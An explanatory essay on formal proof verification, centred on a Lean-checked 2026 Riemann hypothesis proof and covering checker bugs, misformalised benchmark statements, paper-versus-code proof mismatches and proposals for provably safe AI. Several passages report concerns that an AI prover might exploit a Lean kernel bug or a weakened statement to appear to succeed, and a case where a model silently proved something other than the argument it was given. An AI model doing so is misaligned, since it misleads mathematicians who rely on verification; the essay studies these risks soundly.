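In 2005 Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, announced a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq. He followed the 1997 proof. He wrote the program that tests for reducibility in Coq itself, proved that any configuration that passes the test is reducible, and had Coq run the program. The kernel therefore checked both the human argument and the computation. This settled the doubt about whether the special-purpose programs were right. It didn't fully answer Tymoczko, since people still rely on a machine, but they now rely on a general checker that has also processed many other proofs.

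Thomas Hales announced Flyspeck, the project to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture, in January 2003 and finished it in August 2014, according to Xataka. Flyspeck verified the calculations that the referees had given up checking. It took more than 11 years because people had to write most of the formal proof by hand.

The Liquid Tensor Experiment began because Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, had what he called "small lingering doubts" about a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The theorem was meant to support a new foundation for parts of analysis. Johan Commelin, who went on to lead the formalisation, worried that he might spend two years on it and then hear that everyone already knew the theorem because Scholze had proved it. Quanta Magazine's *Lean Computer Program Confirms Peter Scholze Proof* (2021) recounts that he therefore asked Scholze to vouch publicly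 for the importance of the work, which Scholze did in December 2020. Commelin's worry was reasonable, since the same trust in a famous author had let Voevodsky's errors survive for years.

The team completed the formal proof in 2022, and the original needed only minor corrections. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. They could do this because Lean shows its users what remains to be proved at each point, which let them work on one piece at a time. Scholze called the software "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". The experiment settled his doubts and showed that people can formalise a proof that they cannot survey as a whole.

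By September 2026 some mathematicians were waiting for Lean to verify a result before they released it. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released three results about fluid equations with Lean-verified proofs, but held back another because its verification had not finished. In the earlier cases mathematicians had also written an informal proof before anyone formalised it, but the Riemann hypothesis result came without one.

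### The release of 20 November 2026

Levent Alpöge announced his proof in a four-page note on his personal website, writing that he believed he had discovered it "working with Claude". The proof itself came as 14 archive files of Lean code, without a conventional paper. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the exact size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the archives counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments.

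The note gives only fragments of the mathematics. The starting point was a method Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in a simpler setting. Stepanov built polynomials that equal zero many times over at the points he wanted to count. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to "zero many times over", so Alpöge used a chain of transformations called theta lifts instead. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he credited Claude with working out how long the chain had to be. The note's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November.

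Alpöge could not vouch for all of this as an author normally would. He admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He said the Lean code should settle any doubt.

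Many news reports also repeated a remark from Alpöge's note about the length of a written version: "I of course amused myself, and hit 250,000+ pages" (Freedom Bunker, *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?*, 2026). On 23 November he explained that this was a joke and apologised for the confusion. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he finds large numbers funny and had not expected anyone to take the figure literally. Estimates that start from it, such as a hundred years of reading at ten pages every working day, therefore have no basis. The 17 million lines of code are real, but they are also a poor guide to how long the argument has to be, since, in his words, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles."

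### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone describes as checked in Lean. Xataka lists them:

1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a fault in Lean?

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities answered yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and declared "full confidence" in the proof. Much of the detail behind their answers is in a public log by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

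Alpöge used Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis instead of writing a new one. This is reassuring because an author who supplies the definitions can make a theorem easier to prove, by accident or on purpose. Loeffler and Stoll had described Mathlib's definition in a paper more than a year earlier, and specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Someone could still have altered the copy of Mathlib that came with the proof, so Sutherland compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files, and 378 others that Mathlib depends on, with the official versions. They were identical byte for byte.

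Lean compiles the code by running the elaborator over every file and having the kernel check the resulting terms. Dozens of people did this and got the same result, and Sutherland's run finished without an error. Compiling is not quite enough, because a Lean file can run programs while it compiles, and a malicious one could tamper with the outcome. The volunteers therefore also worked with an export, an inert list of every definition, statement and proof term that the theorem depends on. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on an isolated, offline machine produced an identical export of more than 61.5 billion bytes.

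A tool called Comparator addresses the third question. The sceptic writes a challenge file that states the theorem, with "sorry" in place of a proof. The other side submits a solution file with a theorem of the same name and a real proof. Comparator checks that the two statements and the definitions behind them match, and that the proof uses only axioms the sceptic has approved. A typical list of approved axioms, shown on the Lean package index Reservoir, consists of the three standard ones. The method requires the sceptic to control every file, including the build settings, except the solution, according to the tool's instructions as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms.

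For the Riemann proof, the challenge file imported only Mathlib and contained five statements. Comparator verified that they matched Alpöge's theorems, as did con-leche, an independent checker with its own comparison mode, which went through 51,692 declarations on the challenge side. The challenge export, which determines what the theorems mean, is about 0.6% of the size of the proof export.

The last question, about faults in Lean, took the most computing. These were the results in Sutherland's log at 22:05 UTC on 20 November:

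| Check | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean compiles all 175,187 files | finished at 16:43 | no errors |
| Lean's kernel rechecks every file | finished at about 18:17 | accepts all |
| nanoda, written in Rust, checks the export | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | accepts |
| con-leche, written in Lean, checks the export | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | accepts |
| lean4lean, written in Lean, checks every file | finished at about 21:55 | accepts all |
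| Lean's kernel checks the export | running on one thread | no verdict yet |

Calculations in five files also exceeded lean4lean's default step limit, according to the log, but the files passed when Sutherland raised it. Older copies of con-leche and its relative con-ron could not check the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. This was not a rejection, and the current version of con-leche accepted the same file. The Lean environment contained fifteen axioms, all from Lean's own core, but the five theorems depended only on the standard three.

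The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. But Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November, the runs of that kernel on the full export had not yet produced a result, and neither had the kernel stages of the main Comparator run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for. This gap is less serious because the same kernel had already accepted every file separately. A full Comparator run had also succeeded on a longer proof, which uses Alpöge's theorem to derive Robin's inequality, an equivalent statement about sums of divisors.

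Readers can check Sutherland's claims themselves, because he published the export and digital fingerprints that show whether a copy is exact. A 64-thread machine with about 50 GB of memory can repeat the con-leche check in under four minutes. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks independently and found no errors.

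### What the code proves, and its status

One of the five theorems is the Riemann hypothesis. The other four concern Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe how primes are distributed in sequences with a fixed gap, such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The code does not prove the statement about much wider families of functions that mathematicians often call the "generalised Riemann hypothesis". Alpöge wrote that he expected an extended version to follow "with more time".

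The difference matters for theorems that assume a version of the hypothesis. Gary Miller's fast 1976 test for prime numbers needs only the version for Dirichlet L-functions, so the new theorems guarantee that it always gives the right answer. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved a conjecture of Emil Artin about remainders by assuming the hypothesis for another family of functions. The new theorems don't cover that family, so Hooley's result is still conditional.

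The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing doesn't mean the institute doubts the proof. On 25 November a team at Anthropic released two much shorter versions of the code. By the next day Rubinstein had finished checking the more compact one, again without finding errors, according to Techno-Science (2026).

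Sutherland put the chance that anything was "fishy" at approximately zero. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto judged the formal proof exceedingly likely to be correct, but added that no human understood it yet. Both judgements are reasonable, because few published theorems have had every step independently checked so many times, and probably no other theorem of this importance has been understood well enough to explain by so few people.

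### One program marking another's work

Hindustan Times argues that using one computer to check another's work is not circular, though it sounds so, because the two are very different kinds of software. Claude is a statistical model that can produce a convincing argument with a mistake in it, while a kernel applies fixed rules literally. Programmers have also written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

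A stronger form of the objection is that the model that helped find the proof also helped check it. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool in which Claude operates a computer for the user. Part of the idea for con-leche came from an earlier checker that its creator, Joachim Breitner, had used Claude to build. This would be a serious problem if the verdict depended on Claude's opinion, but it came from programs that give the same answer whoever runs them, and dozens of people ran the code on their own machines. The objection is more serious when an AI system has written a checker and nobody has read it closely.

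A fault in Lean itself is a more concrete danger. On 9 September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Its researchers had found a bug that let them present a very short fake proof of the theorem as though Lean had checked it. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in the next one. Alpöge's library uses version 4.33.1, which is a good reason not to rely on a successful compilation in that version alone, though it is no evidence that his proof exploits the bug. The checks by nanoda and con-leche are stronger evidence here, because those programs read the export with their own code.

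Trail of Bits' bug was one of several found in 2026. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that for many years people had found very few bugs that could make a checker accept a false statement. Then AI models became good at looking for them, and 2026 brought a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Some users began to worry that an AI system under pressure to prove a theorem might look for a bug to exploit instead. Breitner had not seen any system do this without being asked. That is useful evidence, but it can't rule out the possibility, because an exploit that worked would look like an ordinary success.

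### Checking the checkers

Lean's developers responded partly by encouraging people to write more checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests checkers against one another, had 36 by early December. These are not fully independent, because many share a programming language and several are variants of one another, such as kefir and kefir-wasm. They also all implement the same logic, so if that logic were inconsistent, every checker could follow it correctly and still accept a false theorem.

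Breitner thought the real fix was a verified checker, meaning one with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Mario Carneiro had been working on one for years. His paper *Lean4Lean* reports that the work had already exposed one bug of the dangerous kind, which the developers fixed. But the theoretical part of the project was unfinished when the bugs of 2026 appeared, so Breitner looked for a quicker solution.

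His first attempt, in July, was a program that would justify each of its steps in set theory, the theory of collections on which mathematicians usually base their subject. The program assigned a set to every Lean expression. Whenever it concluded that a term had a certain type, it also had to prove that the term's set was a member of the type's set. A false statement corresponds here to the empty set, so it can't have a proof, because the proof would have to be a member of that set.

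This program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work at every step made it too slow for practical use. Con-leche's proof of correctness covers the whole checker, so the program doesn't have to justify each step as it runs. The proof guarantees, relative to set theory, that con-leche cannot accept a false theorem. It therefore addresses both coding errors and the worry that Lean's logic is inconsistent. Breitner had only just finished con-leche when Alpöge released his code.

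Several things must still be trusted. Con-leche's correctness proof is itself a formal proof, which another checker has to accept. If a bug in that checker let a faulty correctness proof through, con-leche's guarantee would be worthless. But an invalid proof of the Riemann hypothesis would get through only if con-leche also had a fault that Alpöge's proof happened to trigger, and nanoda and lean4lean missed the error too.

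The reliance on set theory cannot be removed either. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Any proof that Lean's logic is free of contradictions must therefore assume something that this logic cannot prove. Few mathematicians will worry about this, because a contradiction in ordinary set theory would threaten most of their own theorems too. But Carneiro's earlier analysis of Lean's logic used a slightly stronger theory, which adds assumptions about very large infinite sets.

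A correctness proof also applies only to the program as its author wrote it, while the computer runs a compiler's translation, which could introduce errors. One entry in the Arena, con-agua, reduces this risk because it is written in assembly language, which corresponds almost directly to the processor's instructions. The processor itself could still be faulty, and although people can run the program on a different one, they cannot check a processor by proof alone.

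## What people must still read: the statement, the definitions and the specification

Proof checkers can't confirm that the statement in the code is the one people had in mind, no matter how many of them accept the proof. The specification gap is the difference between what someone has formally proved and what people meant or need.

Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that if n is greater than 2, no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Mathematicians assume here that a, b and c are at least 1. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI system that did not exclude 0 could produce a certified proof that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

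Machine checking still leaves people with much less to read. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in a 249-page document, with a Lean proof of each. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) points out that anyone who wants to check the translation has twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. But each statement depends on definitions, which may depend on further definitions, and a careful reader has to check all those that Mathlib's reviewers haven't already vetted. OpenAI listed the results as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI agents had checked the translation so far.

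### A formal statement that looks right

Werner Mnich once asked whether three fractions can have both a sum of 1 and a product of 1. If we write the fractions as a/b, b/c and c/a, everything in the product cancels, so the product is always 1. The question is then whether a/b + b/c + c/a can equal 1. J. W. S. Cassels proved in 1960 that it can't. Lean nevertheless accepts this short proof that it can:

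```
theorem mnich : ∃ a b c : ℚ, a / b + b / c + c / a = 1 :=
  ⟨1, 1, 0, by norm_num⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exist", and ℚ stands for the rational numbers (fractions). The second line sets a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, and the tactic norm_num does the arithmetic. In Lean, any number divided by zero is zero, so the sum is 1/1 + 1/0 + 0/1 = 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.

Lean deliberately uses this convention because a function has to return a value for every input, and returning zero saves authors from proving that the denominator isn't zero whenever they write a fraction. It doesn't lead to contradictions, because rules that need a non-zero denominator, such as (a/b) × b = a, include that as a condition. But a mathematician who reads a/b assumes that b isn't zero, and nothing in this code requires it.

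Adding the conditions a ≠ 0, b ≠ 0 and c ≠ 0 repairs the statement, which then has no proof. But if the author had also written ℤ, for whole numbers, in place of ℚ, the nonzero numbers 4, 5 and 6 would count as a solution. Lean rounds when it divides whole numbers, so 4/5 and 5/6 are rounded down to 0 and 6/4 to 1. A reader could easily miss this error, because the numerators and denominators of fractions are whole numbers anyway.

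An error in a definition is harder to notice, because the theorem can look fine. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 formal statements, started by Google DeepMind and drawn mostly from mathematical research. One early definition was meant to cover polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + x + 5, and it required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. But in Lean a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and in this example the coefficients of x³, x⁴ and so on are 0, which is even. No polynomial could satisfy the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been true only because there were none.

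*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a similar mistake in a problem about repeating words. The word "abcabc" has period 3, because moving three letters along always leads to the same letter. The problem's author defined a word's smallest period by requiring that no smaller number be a period. But every word has period 0, since moving zero letters along changes nothing. The problem's conditions therefore contradicted each other, so Lean could prove any conclusion from them.

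### How common misformalisation is

A misformalisation is a formal statement that doesn't faithfully express the intended one. Most counts of misformalisations come from benchmarks, sets of formal problems that researchers use to test AI systems.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) checked a widely used set of 488 problems, many from competitions, and corrected more than 300 Lean statements. Sixteen of these had been impossible to prove, and many others were easier than the original problem, for example because they left out part of it.

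Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases a program could certify a serious fault, such as a false theorem or contradictory conditions. These figures don't give an error rate, because many problems appear in several versions and many of the warnings are harmless. Half of the 398 cases came from a single benchmark whose files assumed extra axioms.

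Such faults distort test scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems that were impossible to solve as written, and two AI provers solved none of them. After the team corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark many statements were too easy, and correcting them lowered the provers' scores.

Formal Conjectures should do better than most, since people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. Its maintainers have still had to fix 291 misformalisations:

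| Type of error | Number fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the source | 140 | leaving out a condition that the source includes |
| Misunderstanding Lean's types or operations | 103 | forgetting that the natural numbers include 0 |
| Missing an unstated convention | 23 | "for every N" where the source meant "for every large enough N" |
| Copying an error in how the literature reports the problem | 15 | "equal to" where the original had "at most" |
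| Misreading Lean's syntax | 9 | a bracket in the wrong place |
| Copying a mathematical error in the source | 1 | a problem that was wrong as posed |

These are only the errors that someone found. An audit of 100 statements gives a better idea of the error rate. It found 14 unfaithful statements, of which seven were still valid problems at least as hard as intended, four were unprovable, and three were too weak. The weak ones matter most to someone reading about a solved problem, because an AI system could prove one and appear to have settled the original question.

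On 30 November 2025 news spread that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had proved Paul Erdős's Problem 124 in Lean without help. Within an hour of Nguyễn (2025) starting the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm that the formal statement was right. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the statement was weaker than Erdős had intended and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* mentions a different fault, an unintended extra condition, and notes that Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Both accounts can be correct, because removing the unused condition wouldn't turn the statement into the question Erdős had in mind.

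*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that only 6.5% of 200 AI-generated solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct" when Google DeepMind had them graded. Lean would reject the solutions with faulty reasoning, but it would accept a sound argument that answered a misreading of the question, as some of the 200 did. A complete Lean proof therefore closes only part of the gap between generated and correct solutions, although the paper says it closes the gap.

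AI systems can help find misformalisations as well as exploit them. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, on their open problems. When it proves or disproves one, the cause is usually an error in the formal statement. The maintainers also write small test theorems about new definitions. A test requiring one example of a polynomial with odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition immediately.

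AI systems have been less reliable at judging translations by reading them. An AI judge marked 97% of one set of translations correct, but when Ospanov and colleagues had people review the same set, the reviewers accepted only about 66%. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for errors in 92 problems. It caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its reports were right. A judge that raises many false alarms is still useful if a person checks what it flags, but one that approves many translations that reviewers would reject gives false assurance. Newer models may well do better.

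### When the paper and the code contain different proofs

Even a correct formal statement doesn't guarantee that the paper published with it contains a correct proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) explains how this can happen. An AI system starts with a correct formal statement and an informal proof, drafts a Lean proof, and revises it until Lean accepts it. If the informal proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it, and no step compares the reasoning in the code with the reasoning in the paper.

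They tried this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserted that both factors were non-negative. At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it instead found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Anyone told that "the proof" had passed Lean's check might have trusted the false one.

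Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which exists as both a paper and Lean code. One involves Lemma 8.6, which is about an operation that reverses differentiation in a fixed direction. The result can be less smooth than the original function, so controlling m derivatives of the result requires controlling more than m derivatives of the original. The paper uses m + 4, but the closest theorem in the code uses m + 5, which is a stronger assumption for the same conclusion.

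The difference comes from the proofs. Both break the function into waves and add up a bound for each wave. In the paper, a wave of frequency k contributes at most a constant times 1/k³. The number of waves with frequency near k grows in proportion to k, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/k², which is finite. The code uses 1/k⁴ instead, which requires one more derivative. This discrepancy looks minor, since the functions in the lemma have derivatives of every order, but it means that Lean has not verified the lemma as printed.

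The other difference is larger and occurs in an argument that two solutions must be the same. Both the paper and the code need to bound the effect of pressure far from the centre. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities, whereas the code's also depends on how steeply that difference varies. Bastounis and colleagues found that neither the bounds nor their proofs match. The paper relies on a published theorem about one type of estimate, while the code proves its bound without that theorem.

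They don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That is a good defence of the theorem but not of the paper, because if there are two proofs, Lean has checked only one of them, and people are reading the other.

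The statement of the theorem is easier to trust. OpenAI took it from Formal Conjectures and made only cosmetic changes, so the people who wrote it weren't the ones trying to prove it. As Torres notes, the mismatch couldn't occur in the Riemann hypothesis release because it had no written proof.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can guarantee faithful translation in general. They imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. The book then defines r as 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation is x + y = n, it always has the solution x = n and y = 0, so neither n nor r exists. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts it.

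To avoid this mistake for every possible equation, a translator would have to decide whether a suitable n exists, and no algorithm can always do that. But the result concerns a translator that never makes a mistake and never gives up on a text it could have translated. A more cautious one could refuse to continue without a proof that n exists, though it would then reject some legitimate texts, as a careful human translator would.

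Meta's attempt to translate whole textbooks is better evidence of the practical difficulty. In spring 2026 the company announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. It relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who looked at one book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements and couldn't find any formalised statement without a fatal error.

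### What verified software does and doesn't guarantee

Programmers faced the specification gap long before mathematicians did, because there is no theorem to prove about a program until someone writes down what it is supposed to do.

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls other programs' access to the computer's memory and processor. This kind of kernel is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4's 8,700 lines of C code behave only as an abstract specification allows, which rules out crashes and several common types of security hole. The work uncovered more than a hundred bugs that earlier testing had missed. Later proofs established that seL4 stops programs from reading or altering data without permission.

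The seL4 proof ran to about 200,000 lines, which people can leave to the proof assistant. Someone must still read the abstract specification, which has about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the program. The saving is therefore much smaller than in mathematics, where a famous conjecture may take a line or two to state. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that the seL4 team had to revise the specification extensively to make it match the behaviour they intended.

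The original seL4 proof also assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors. The confidentiality proof still doesn't cover timing. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from how long a processor takes to do things. Spectre didn't contradict the seL4 proofs, but affected processors could still leak secrets.

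Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed CompCert, a verified compiler for C, and proved that if a C program has a well-defined meaning, CompCert's translation into machine instructions preserves that meaning. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers on randomly generated programs. They reported more than 325 bugs across the compilers, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at least once. They found such errors in a part of CompCert that Leroy's team had not yet verified, but none in the verified part after about six years of processor time.

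They also found a fault in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has room for a number between −32,768 and 32,767, and CompCert sometimes tried to put −44,432 there. The description didn't include this limit, so the proof was valid, but for a processor that accepts a wider range of numbers than the real one. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction, so the fault did no harm.

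In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for such faults more systematically in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each lets several computers share data even when messages arrive late or out of order. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk or the user, three were in specifications, and two were in the tools that ran the verification. In Verdi, a user could insert a second command into the text of the first. One of the faulty tools could report success after an interrupted check.

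The study found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. These rules are notoriously hard to get right, and the developers had verified them. The study is therefore good evidence for formal verification, as well as against careless claims about it. Most of the bugs were at the boundary of the verified code, where the developers had made false assumptions about the outside world, so that boundary is a good place to start testing a verified system when time is limited.

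### Proofs about models and guarantees for AI systems

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that nobody can prove how a physical computer will behave. A proof about a program shows what will happen if the machine works as the axioms describe, and we can only find out by observation whether it does. His argument was controversial among computer scientists at the time, but the PowerPC bug is an example of what he described. A proof about a bridge, a drug or a robot is likewise a proof about a model, and whether the model matches the world has to be checked by observation.

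In May 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed using proofs to make AI systems safe. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls for three components: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes the effects people find acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model, or a bound on the probability that it does. The attraction is that people would need to understand the model and the specification but not the AI system itself, much as they need to understand a theorem's statement but not its 17-million-line proof.

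Critics object that for the most serious risks nobody knows how to write either one. A programmer could prove that a machine that makes DNA to order refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. But "never make anything that could start an epidemic" is a claim about human bodies and societies, and no formal model of those is close to accurate enough. Andrew Dickson made this argument in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, and doubted that advances in AI would soon supply the missing models.

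Supporters reply that useful guarantees don't need a model of everything. Later in 2024, David Manheim gave the example of self-driving cars, drawing on rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye had published in 2017. One of the rules sets a safe following distance. In a simplified version, two cars travel at 20 metres per second. The one behind reacts within half a second and then slows by at least 5 metres per second every second, while the one in front slows by at most 8. The car behind needs at most 10 metres to react and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to brake, and the one in front travels at least 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres before it stops. If the cars start at least 25 metres apart, they can't collide.

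That is a real proof, and an engineer can follow it and test each assumption. But if ice halves the braking of the car behind, that car needs 90 metres to stop and a safe gap would be 65 metres, so the cars crash even though the proof is still valid. Dalrymple and colleagues also address this problem. They propose that the model allow for uncertainty, and that the system monitor its surroundings and switch to a safer mode when they stop matching the model. This works if the monitor detects the ice in time and a safer mode exists. A car may be able to slow down, but it is much less clear what the safer mode would be for an AI system that advises a government or writes software for thousands of companies.

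Since then, progress has been faster on the proofs than on the specifications. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the approach with a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues tested how well language models could write verified programs from formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and on 27% in Lean. These results make it more plausible that AI systems will be able to write the verified code. But every task came with a specification, and no formal specification exists for "don't cause an epidemic".

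## Checking by random tests and cross-examination

A reader and a proof checker both go through an argument step by step. Computer scientists have also found ways to become almost certain that a claim is true without seeing most of the work behind it. They call whoever makes the claim the prover and whoever checks it the verifier. A protocol is the set of rules both must follow. The verifier usually must make some random choices, because a prover who knew what the verifier would check could cheat everywhere else.

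### Freivalds's test

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two matrices, you take each row of the first with each column of the second, multiply the matching entries and add up the results. Suppose someone claims this product:

```
A = 1 2    B = 5 6    claimed AB = 19 22
    3 4        7 8                 43 51
```

The top-left entry is right, since 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The bottom-right entry should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, so the claim is false.

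In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to catch such errors without redoing the multiplication. The verifier picks a random vector, here a column of 0s and 1s, multiplies B by it, and multiplies A by the result. If the claimed product is correct, multiplying it by the same vector must give the same answer. With the vector (1, 1), B gives (11, 15), and A turns this into (41, 93). The claimed product gives (41, 94), which exposes the error. With (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), because the 0 cancels the column that contains the error.

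At least half of all vectors expose any given error. The vectors can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the position that matches the faulty column. Changing that position from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two answers, so the gap can be zero for at most one vector in each pair. The chance that a false product passes 20 independent trials is therefore at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, ordinary matrix multiplication takes a billion multiplications, while the 20 trials take at most 60 million.

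The test works so well because a single wrong entry makes half of the possible checks fail. If the verifier instead recalculated 20 random entries of the large product, and only one of the million entries was wrong, the verifier would miss the error 99.998% of the time.

### Interactive proofs

Freivalds's verifier can work alone. In an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, the verifier also questions the prover. A well-known example by Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson uses graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic, or match, if relabelling the dots of one can turn it into the other, and that relabelling is a short certificate that they match. But nobody knows a kind of short certificate that always exists when two graphs don't match, and checking every relabelling would mean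 ruling out more than 10³² of them for graphs with only 30 dots.

A prover can convince a verifier that two graphs are not isomorphic as follows:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs.
2. The verifier relabels its dots at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover names the graph it came from.
4. They repeat this until the verifier is satisfied.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, the relabelled graph could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is again 1 in 1,048,576. After 20 correct answers, the verifier is convinced that the graphs differ but does not know what distinguishes them.

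In 1990 Adi Shamir proved a general theorem about this method, IP = PSPACE, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a prover can convince a fast verifier of every true "yes". PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Shamir showed that these classes are the same. One such question is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. A complete winning strategy may be far too large to write down, but a prover could still convince a verifier in a feasible number of exchanges.

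The prover and verifier first translate the question into a claim about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 10 or less agree at no more than 10 points. If the prover gives a false polynomial, it will almost certainly differ from the true one at a point picked at random from a billion. As in Freivalds's test, the translation lets nearly every possible check expose a single lie. The theorem puts no limit on the prover's computing power, though, and a real prover might never finish the calculations.

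### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a prover has coloured a large map with three colours and wants to keep the colouring secret. The prover swaps the three colours at random and seals each country's colour in its own envelope. The verifier picks two neighbouring countries and opens their envelopes, which should contain different colours. They then repeat the process with a new random swap and new envelopes.

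If no valid colouring exists, at least one pair of neighbours shares a colour. On a map with 100 borders, the verifier has at least a 1% chance of finding such a pair in each round, so a cheating prover survives 1,400 rounds less than once in a million attempts. An honest prover reveals nothing about how the map is coloured, because in each round the verifier sees only two different colours chosen at random, which anyone could have made up without a colouring.

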